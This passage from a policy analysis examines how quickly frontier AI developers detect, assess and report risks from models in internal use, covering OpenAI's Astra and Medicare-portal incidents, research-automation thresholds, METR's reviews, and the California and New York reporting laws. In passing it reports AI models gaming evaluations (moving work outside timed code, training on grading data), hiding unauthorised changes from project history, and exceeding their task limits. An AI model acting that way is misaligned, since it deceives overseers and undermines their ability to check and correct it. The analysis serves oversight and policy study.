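| Intrusion until OpenAI's email | 19 June to 10 September | 83 |
| Email until the portal goes offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the intrusion by searching its own records, which covered billions of test and training runs. Nobody in Australia appears to have noticed it in the 83 days before the email. The count starts at the intrusion because the date of the model's first internal use is not public, so the total delay could be longer.

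OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there read it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until 19 September, nine days after the email and 92 days after the intrusion. The government was responsible for that last part of the delay, but a direct call from OpenAI to the government's cyber security agency would probably have shortened it.

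The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long". The company told the government that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking first is reasonable when a search of old records turns up many possible cases, and a false alarm would have made some work for the agency. But Services Australia took only four days to confirm the flaw after reading the email. With a provisional warning in mid-August, the portal could have been closed about a month sooner. The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks calls for notice within one day of detection, even if much about the outbreak is still unclear.

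OpenAI has since announced that it will publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to news reports cited in a ministerial aide's email of 18 September, which Information Age quotes. If the longer limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, 13 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The aide's summary gives no limit for incidents that need a major investigation. OpenAI also decides which category an incident belongs to, much as Anthropic decides when its 30 days begin.

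### Astra: a finding that came before release

With Astra, a threshold finding did give the first notice. In early August, a few days of testing at OpenAI indicated large advances in coding and cyberattacks. On the evening of August 6, after specialists had also assessed the model, the company concluded that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Once OpenAI had test results, it took only days to reach a decision and report it.

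The wording made this speed possible, because "cannot rule out" is a much lower bar than proof. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. The pause implies that some work with Astra had until then run under weaker controls than OpenAI now considered necessary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold as of 18 August. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

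OpenAI took 25 more days to confirm the finding. Astra had scored perfectly on one exploit-writing test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two unknown flaws. In assessments led by specialists, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026). Because the strictest controls already applied, the 25-day delay reduced safety inside the company only slightly.

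OpenAI stopped some work that summer for reasons other than the August finding. It had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August while it set stricter requirements for the systems that run would use. OpenAI says it slowed down because of both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. The two-week pause was thus a response to the breach, and OpenAI added the extra monitoring and the strictest controls on Astra because of the threshold finding.

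The announcement of 7 August gave people outside OpenAI 27 days' notice before the release began. Software makers could learn from it that a model with such abilities probably existed, but not where their own products were weak. To address this, OpenAI planned to give defenders access to advanced cyber functions in stages, starting with a small group of testers and then adding more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards on the general version might interrupt legitimate work.

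The total delay is unknown because OpenAI has not said when Astra entered internal use. A model of the same family was already in tests on 19 July, 19 days before the announcement. If staff had been using Astra since then or earlier, detection took weeks, however quickly the company moved afterwards. The duty also depended on when OpenAI chose to run the tests. Who does this testing is disputed. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July, while OpenAI says the team still exists.

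### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests, as Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company held the model back because of its behaviour, not because it had reached a new level of ability. The decision is good evidence that internal findings can delay a release. But withholding a model from customers does not in itself end its use by staff, and the summer's incidents all began inside the company.

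OpenAI has acknowledged that its framework needs to change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting it. The company does not appear to have published the new version by late November, so the April 2025 version is still the latest public statement of its thresholds.

OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of that text. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. The review before internal deployment applies even if the model has not been found to reach "Critical", and it comes earlier than the old duty at "High", which could wait until release. OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access during research,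 which addresses the weeks before first internal use, when the Hugging Face agents were already causing trouble. The Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may check OpenAI's decisions, but both belong to OpenAI, so a model could pass the review and enter internal use without anyone outside knowing.

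## Thresholds for AI research automation: measuring a speed-up while it happens

OpenAI needed only a few days of testing to see that Astra was unusually good at cyberattacks, because an attempt to break into a hardened browser clearly succeeds or fails. No comparable test shows whether a model speeds up AI research. The effect appears in how fast a company's later models improve. Measuring that takes months, but the speed-up would begin during internal use.

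In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic describes the danger as a feedback loop in which AI development accelerates AI development. It wants its threshold to trigger early in the loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

### Three companies' definitions

The table is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

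| Company | What the models can do | How fast AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | No condition |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Outperform human research scientists | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
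| Google DeepMind | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Substantially faster because of AI, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate |

At Anthropic, and at OpenAI's "Critical" level, either condition is enough. Google DeepMind treats its two as separate levels.

Anthropic defines progress in terms of the overall capabilities of AI models. Version 3.0 of its policy described compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, which could also be read as doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 excluded that reading, according to Anthropic's log of changes. The two readings differ greatly. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, so effective scale grows ninefold. A company moving at double speed would fit two such years into one,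 increasing its effective scale by a factor of about 81.

The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Increases from more staff or computing power would not count.

In its framework, OpenAI calls the ability condition for "Critical" a leading indicator and the pace condition a lagging one. If "several months" means three, and models improve five times as fast as in 2024, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time the pace condition is met. Google DeepMind's pace condition also lags, since it applies once AI has accelerated progress.

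Anthropic's definition is more flexible because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic could declare the threshold reached before the doubling happens, but it would need evidence other than the pace of progress. The policy also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties. Anthropic previously had an earlier threshold, for models able to automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with the threshold for sabotage.

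### How long a doubling takes to show

A pace can be measured only by comparing models finished at different times, and each score is somewhat off the trend. Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 15 points a year, and on 1 January it begins to rise by 30. How long the change takes to become clear depends on a few assumptions:

- The company finishes and scores a new model every three months, starting on 1 January.
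- Scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, because a given set of benchmarks suits some models better than others.
- The company knows the old pace exactly.
- The change is clear when the measured pace exceeds the old one by at least three standard errors. (The standard error is the typical size of the mistake in an estimate.)

If the company fits a straight line through n models that are d years apart, with noise σ, the standard error of the pace is

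σ / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12)).

Here σ is 2 and d is 0.25. The true increase is 15 points a year, so the last column is 15 divided by the standard error.

| Date | Models scored | Standard error, points a year | Increase in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 2 | 11.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 July | 3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 October | 4 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The change becomes clear on 1 October, nine months after it began. By then the index has risen 22.5 points, which would have taken 18 months at the old pace. Luck can shift the date, so the company has about a 36% chance of a clear result in July and about a 12% chance of still lacking one in October.

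Detecting the speed-up still takes nine months if the company has to estimate the old pace from five models of the previous year. The wait grows to 15 months if the noise is 4 points or the pace rises by only half. Scoring a new model every six weeks shortens the wait only to seven and a half months, because a pace is easiest to measure over a long period.

The example favors the company in two ways. It assumes that a helpful model's effect shows up in the very next model. If a new model takes longer than three months to build, the first ones scored after 1 January will have benefited little from the helpful model. The example also leaves out the time needed to find the cause of a faster pace, a step that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind require.

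Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress mainly to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed. It argues that if capabilities are not accelerating, AI cannot be causing an acceleration. This argument is reasonable over a long enough period but weak in the first months, because a true doubling would look much like noise on 1 April and could easily go unnoticed in July.

### The verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

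Section 2.3 of the system card, published six weeks after Mythos Preview was first used internally, shows how Anthropic applied its definition to the model. Anthropic had once relied on automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly speed up research. Mythos Preview passed nearly all the marks Anthropic had set. For instance, it made one piece of code 399 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold gain with 40 hours of human work. Earlier models had already passed most of the marks, so the tests could no longer rule out a research speed-up. Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways, by moving work outside the timed part of a program and by training on the data meant for grading it. Anthropic excluded those runs.

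Anthropic then surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

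The most important evidence was daily experience. After talking with staff and watching their work, the official responsible for the policy concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic described sessions in which the model failed. In one, it wrote a technical tutorial, and the user kept finding errors even after twice asking it to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for this kind of judgment is hard to explain to outsiders.

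The results of an outside test were more favourable. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement them. The problem suited AI better than most research does, because its feedback was clear and fairly fast. But the testers had little time, so the model might have done better with more.

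Anthropic also measured the pace of progress by adapting an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines benchmark results into one score per model. Its version used about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Anthropic then divided the recent slope of its best models' scores by the earlier slope. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it took as the turning point. Mythos Preview's score was very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

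A doubling therefore lay close to the low end of Anthropic's range. On these figures, a company that looked only at pace could not have ruled the threshold out, and Anthropic's case depended on showing that AI was not the cause. It gave four reasons:

- People involved in the advances it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to publish, because the details are commercially sensitive research.
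- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models. Nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale.
- In the first weeks of internal use, some staff credited the model with major research contributions. When Anthropic checked, the contributions were real but smaller or different from what they had first seemed.

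The second reason implies that Mythos Preview did not cause the bend, but it does not rule out a speed-up in the following months, because of the same lag as in the worked example. The third reason depends on how far faster researchers can speed up progress without more computing power, which is difficult to estimate and for which Anthropic gives no number. Anthropic estimates that fourfold productivity less than doubles the overall pace, and that a doubling would require a gain about ten times larger. If pace grows as productivity to the power e, and 40-fold productivity doubles it, then e = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. Fourfold productivity would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast (4^0.19). The verdict is sensitive to e, because if e were 0.5, fourfold productivity would already have doubled the pace.

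Anthropic concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. That conclusion seems reasonable for April, because the model often made mistakes that a good researcher would not. But it rested mostly on one official's judgment and on interviews that readers could not examine.

### METR's review of the February evidence

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks show what AI models can do but not how much the models speed up AI development, and that evidence of the speed-up has to come from inside the companies. METR had a chance to judge some of this evidence when it reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

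METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research was very low. But it finds the evidence in the report inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR found several faults in it:

- On the crucial question, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
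- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a threshold in or out. One table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five people initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify their views, which might have pushed the result towards low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations.
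- METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about the effect of AI on people's work.

Five of the 16 therefore gave a worrying first answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered significantly more capable. If the questions were similar, the survey results barely distinguished the two models.

METR also objected to Anthropic's underlying argument that a model unable to automate research fully posed little risk. Progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR asked for measures that give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time and spending on the various inputs to AI research.

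METR concluded that the risk was low largely because of outside evidence. It had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Nobody would have that public experience with a model used only internally. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

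METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic's staff had already been using Mythos Preview for ten days, and the review did not cover that model. METR sent Anthropic the finished version on 27 April, 52 days after starting. Anthropic gave METR non-public material and removed nothing from the text, although it had the right to veto publication.

### Counting the work that AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that could change before the pace of progress does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The best known of these is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype that the company plans to update regularly.

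Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

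Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

The rise is too large to be a rounding error, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate or underrate AI's contribution, and outsiders cannot check the ratings without the underlying records. A more serious problem is that AI systems could manipulate the evidence, and Anthropic warns in its policy that analysts must consider this possibility once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments. Nothing suggests that this happened with the index, but independent ratings of a sample by people would make the index more credible.

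Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, but a share of work is a poor measure of speed. If the 26% that Claude drives now takes no staff time and everything else takes as long as before, the whole takes 74% of the former time, so the work goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI also halves the time for the 64% on which it collaborates, the total falls to 42% of the former time (the remaining 10% plus half of 64%), and the work goes about 2.4 times as fast. The same index is compatible with either speed-up, or with none if people spend the saved time checking what AI produced.

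*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the August figure fairly quickly, on 17 September, 17 days after the month ended. But the public received the February figure on the same day, about 200 days after that month ended. During those six and a half months, AI took over the lead on a quarter of Anthropic's research work, and outsiders had no series of figures with which to track the change.

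OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had achieved an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The intern is a company goal, not a level in the Preparedness Framework. It seems to fall short of the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of "High", but a few days' work for a skilled researcher is not far from what such an engineer might do. A milestone like this can give early notice of growing ability, provided outsiders can find out how OpenAI measured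 it.

### Early signs and late confirmation

Five days after publishing the index, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The share of work led by AI had risen from almost nothing to a quarter, but Anthropic reports in the model's system card that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" of progress. It also describes the model as far from replacing its research staff.

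One explanation is that AI had taken over work that was not holding progress back. If computing power or the judgment of senior researchers is the bottleneck, handing more of the coding to Claude changes little. Another is that the effect had not had time to show. In the worked example, a doubling that began on 1 July would be only 1.3 standard errors from the old trend three months later. A September finding of no sustained doubling is therefore good evidence against a doubling under way since the winter, but poor evidence against one that started in the summer.

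Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and, separately, whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research while the company was developing the model. Only the second question involves measuring past progress. METR had access to the model for ten business days and set it five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did not try to establish whether Anthropic had complied with its thresholds. Anthropic says that outside testing was consistent with its own verdict.

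An early measure based on the share of work done by AI can raise a false alarm if that share rises but progress doesn't speed up. It can also miss a real speed-up, because a model that does only 5% of the work could discover a much better training method and accelerate progress while the measure hardly changes. Anthropic thinks such narrow but powerful help is unlikely and expects that staff would notice it. They might, but the early claims about Mythos Preview show that first impressions of a model's contribution can be wrong.

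A late measure is closer to what the threshold is about, but it has problems besides being slow. One exceptional model can look like a lasting change. If models can already answer most of the benchmark questions, too few hard ones may be left to show a real acceleration. Progress also depends on several inputs, so if growth in computing power slowed while AI made research more efficient, the index could stay on its old trend. A feedback loop would then have begun without meeting Anthropic's condition. A deliberate slowdown across the industry would have the same effect.

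Other early measures could fill some of these gaps. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models in-house goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also report benchmark scores for research ability at every major update of an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Such figures can change within weeks of first internal use. For instance, a rise in computing power for internal models would show that a company finds them useful before anyone can measure what they have achieved.

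Besides putting trade secrets at risk, publishing such figures could reveal a shift towards internal use, which Charnock and colleagues concede could push a company's competitors to speed up their own research. They propose high-level summaries for the public and details for regulators or trusted outsiders. But a summary vague enough not to harm the company may not show whether a threshold is near.

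The same conflict affected the closest outside look so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to remove confidential information that might help other developers move faster. Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

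## California and New York: quarterly summaries of internal risk

METR could study research automation at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. But since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large AI developers to send a state agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, whether or not they plan to release them. New York has enacted a very similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, a calendar date triggers each summary, and the company has some influence over that date.

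### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on two groups. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of a training run, before the model can do anything. It doesn't have to tell anyone that it is covered, because California keeps no register of developers.

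SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report by the time it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A large developer must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. The company's own staff are not a third party, so the report isn't due until after the weeks of internal use. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count as deployment either, so a review by an organisation such as METR does not make the report due earlier.

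"Deploy" in SB 53 still covers more than public release, because it includes limited release to third parties. This matters for the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's launch partners. If the model exceeds the compute limit, and partners were already using it mainly to find flaws in their own software in March 2026, the transparency report was due when they got access, some weeks before Anthropic published its system card. Anthropic could answer that the early access was mainly for evaluating the model, and outsiders would need to see the terms of access to settle the point.

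SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. In that incident the model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight;
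- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include AI research automation, so a company that found its research going twice as fast would have to report this only if it was part of an assessment of one of the listed dangers.

For the period before deployment, the law relies mostly on a large developer's own framework, a public document on how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets and tests its capability thresholds, protects the weights of unreleased models, and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

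The law does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper list several possible meanings, including how long staff have used a model, how much they use it and how far they rely on its output. All of these build up only after first internal use, so a company could delay the review until staff already depend on the model.

California also sets no standard for the review. The company must describe its approach and then follow it, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the plan doesn't have to meet a minimum standard. Once the company has published the framework, breaking it carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A voluntary deadline becomes enforceable if the company writes it into the framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave deadlines out.

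The only regular report on internal use goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). A large developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. OES does not have to agree to the schedule. The clause covers only assessments the developer has made, and does not itself require any.

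### A reporting calendar in days

Suppose a company finishes its assessment *a* days after first internal use and reports to OES every *T* days. OES then hears about the model between *a* and almost *a* + *T* days after first internal use, or *a* + *T*/2 days on average. With quarterly reports, *T* is about 91. The table shows some cases from 2027. The quarterly dates are the last days of March, June, September and December, and the company with a six-month schedule reports on 31 March and 30 September.

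| First internal use | Assessment finished | Schedule | OES hears | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 30 March | Quarterly | 31 March | 1 |
| 1 April | 1 April | Quarterly | 30 June | 90 |
| 30 March | 13 April | Quarterly | 30 June | 92 |
| 18 March | 1 April | Quarterly | 30 June | 104 |
| 1 April | 1 April | Six-monthly | 30 September | 182 |
| 1 April | Never | Either | No date | No limit |

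In the first two rows, starting internal use two days later lengthens the delay from 1 day to 90. But the one-day case is unrealistic, because the company would have to assess the model on its first day of use and add the result to a summary it is about to send. If the assessment takes two weeks, a model that enters use just before a reporting date is not covered until the next summary, 92 days after its first use. The fourth row shows the longest delay under quarterly reporting for a two-week assessment, which occurs when the company finishes the assessment one day after a reporting date. Nothing in SB 53 prevents the company from choosing that timing.

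A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. A large developer would struggle to avoid assessments for long, because its framework must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, and it must follow the framework. But the framework might require an assessment only when a model reaches a certain capability threshold. The company would then have to find that the model had reached the threshold before a summary was due, and any delay in that finding would delay the summary. The law also doesn't require a company to tell OES that it has nothing to report. If a reporting date passes without a summary, OES cannot tell from that alone whether the company made no assessment or broke the law.

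The law also doesn't explain what makes a schedule "reasonable". A company that publishes its own risk reports every six months could plausibly propose the same interval to OES, which would double the longest wait. It could also choose a faster schedule, such as a summary whenever a new model enters internal use.

The companies' actual schedules are not public, but summaries sent at the end of each calendar quarter would have had mixed results for the models of 2026. OES would have received a summary on Mythos Preview on 31 March, day 35 of internal use and a week before the public announcement. If OpenAI began using GPT-6 Astra internally in July, the first summary on it would have arrived on 30 September, 54 days after OpenAI's public warning and 27 days after the release began.

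These figures are total delays only if OES is the body meant to respond, and it is poorly placed to do so. It receives a summary, not the test results, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a model or stop its use. OES must also restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The law allows OES and the state's Attorney General to pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this provision does not mention the summaries of internal risk. If a summary described a new ability to break into hospital networks, the law provides no route for OES to warn the hospitals.

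### Incident reports start with harm or discovery

SB 53 has much shorter deadlines for incidents. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
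- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A test designed to provoke such behaviour does not count.

A finding that a model can break into hardened systems does not count as any of these. Under this provision, the developer does not have to report even the theft of the model's weights until someone is hurt.

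This was a deliberate choice. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The reporting system is also modelled on adverse-event reporting, in which an authority collects accounts of problems with products in use. Such a system relies on injuries, which are easier to establish than a model's abilities, and it helps people learn from accidents, but it can't warn anyone before the first harm.

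Deception of the developer is the exception, since it can count before anyone is hurt. Some of Mythos Preview's behaviour came close to this, such as making sure that unauthorised changes would not appear in a project's history. The company is again the first to judge whether that behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The deadlines also start at discovery, so the time between an incident and its report can be longer than the deadline. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the undefined terms that companies need to define for themselves. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal probably fell outside the law, because nobody was hurt. If the law had covered it, and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two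 weeks before the company wrote to the Australian agency. But a reporting deadline doesn't shorten the weeks before discovery, and the report would have gone to California, not Australia.

Under SB 53, staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not punish them for it. They don't have to wait for harm, a quarterly date or the company's own finding, so this is the only channel in the law that could carry a warning on the first day of internal use. It depends on someone being willing to take the risk of reporting, and legislators removed contractors from the protection in the final amendments.

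### Why the summaries are confidential

An earlier version of California's bill required companies to publish risk assessments for models in internal use. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill in July 2025 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. By September, the bill instead had companies send confidential summaries to OES, a change the committee's analysis lists as another concession to opponents. The committee still thought these summaries particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment.

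SB 53 exempts the summaries, incident reports and employees' reports from California's public records law. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify any limit on public access to government documents. The Legislature's stated reason is that these documents may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

The business groups TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called quarterly reports unnecessary. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could steal the summaries from OES, and that the law would then reduce safety. In support, they quoted the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The group had written that developers could publish general details about risks without undermining security, but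 should disclose specific weaknesses carefully and give advance notice to those able to fix them.

This advice is a good reason to keep the details of a weakness out of public view. It is also a reason to tell the people who can repair it, which SB 53 does not provide for. The security argument is even weaker for basic facts, such as whether a company filed a summary, when it did so, and how many models the summary covered. A thief could do little with these facts, but the public needs them to check whether companies are obeying the law.

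### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and she signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original provisions with text very close to California's. It defines "deploy", catastrophic risk and critical safety incident the same way, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined.

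There are still differences in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) that affect timing.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to |
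| Passing summaries to other agencies | Not on the list of reports that may be passed on | Allowed |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes |

New York's office can refuse a slow schedule, so a company cannot double the longest wait on its own. If the office insists on quarterly reports, the calendar above also applies in New York, including the 104-day case. The office can also send a summary to another government body that can act on it. It may consider how severe an incident is, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate. As in California, the summaries are not public.

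The incident deadline is shorter and has a clearer start. A company must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Once it has the main facts, it can't extend the deadline by leaving an investigation open. In the Medicare example, again assuming the incident had counted, a 72-hour period starting on 12 August would have ended on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. Business groups in California had objected even to a 15-day deadline, because a company may not have all the facts by then. Both states address this by letting companies amend a report later.

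Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* reports that a large developer must file a statement of its identity, ownership and contacts to operate in New York. It must renew the statement every two years or after a material change, and failure to comply costs $1,000 a day. The office will therefore know whom to ask when a summary does not arrive, but the statement will not show which models the developer uses internally.

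The contents page of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lists a section on rulemaking. The office might be able to use such a power to clarify a term like "extensively" without waiting for the legislature. From 2028 the office must produce an annual report on anonymised incidents and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This could include what it has learned from the summaries, whereas California's annual report is limited to incidents.

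### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law also requires annual audits from 2028. California legislators had considered requiring independent audits from 2030, but they dropped that provision in September 2025, along with public disclosure of internal risk assessments.

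An annual audit is too slow to warn anyone about a new model. If a model enters internal use the day after an audit, a year may pass before the next one. But audits can make the faster reports more reliable. If auditors are allowed to see a company's internal records, they could find an assessment the company never summarised, or a model it never assessed. Neither OES nor New York's office could discover either from the summaries alone.

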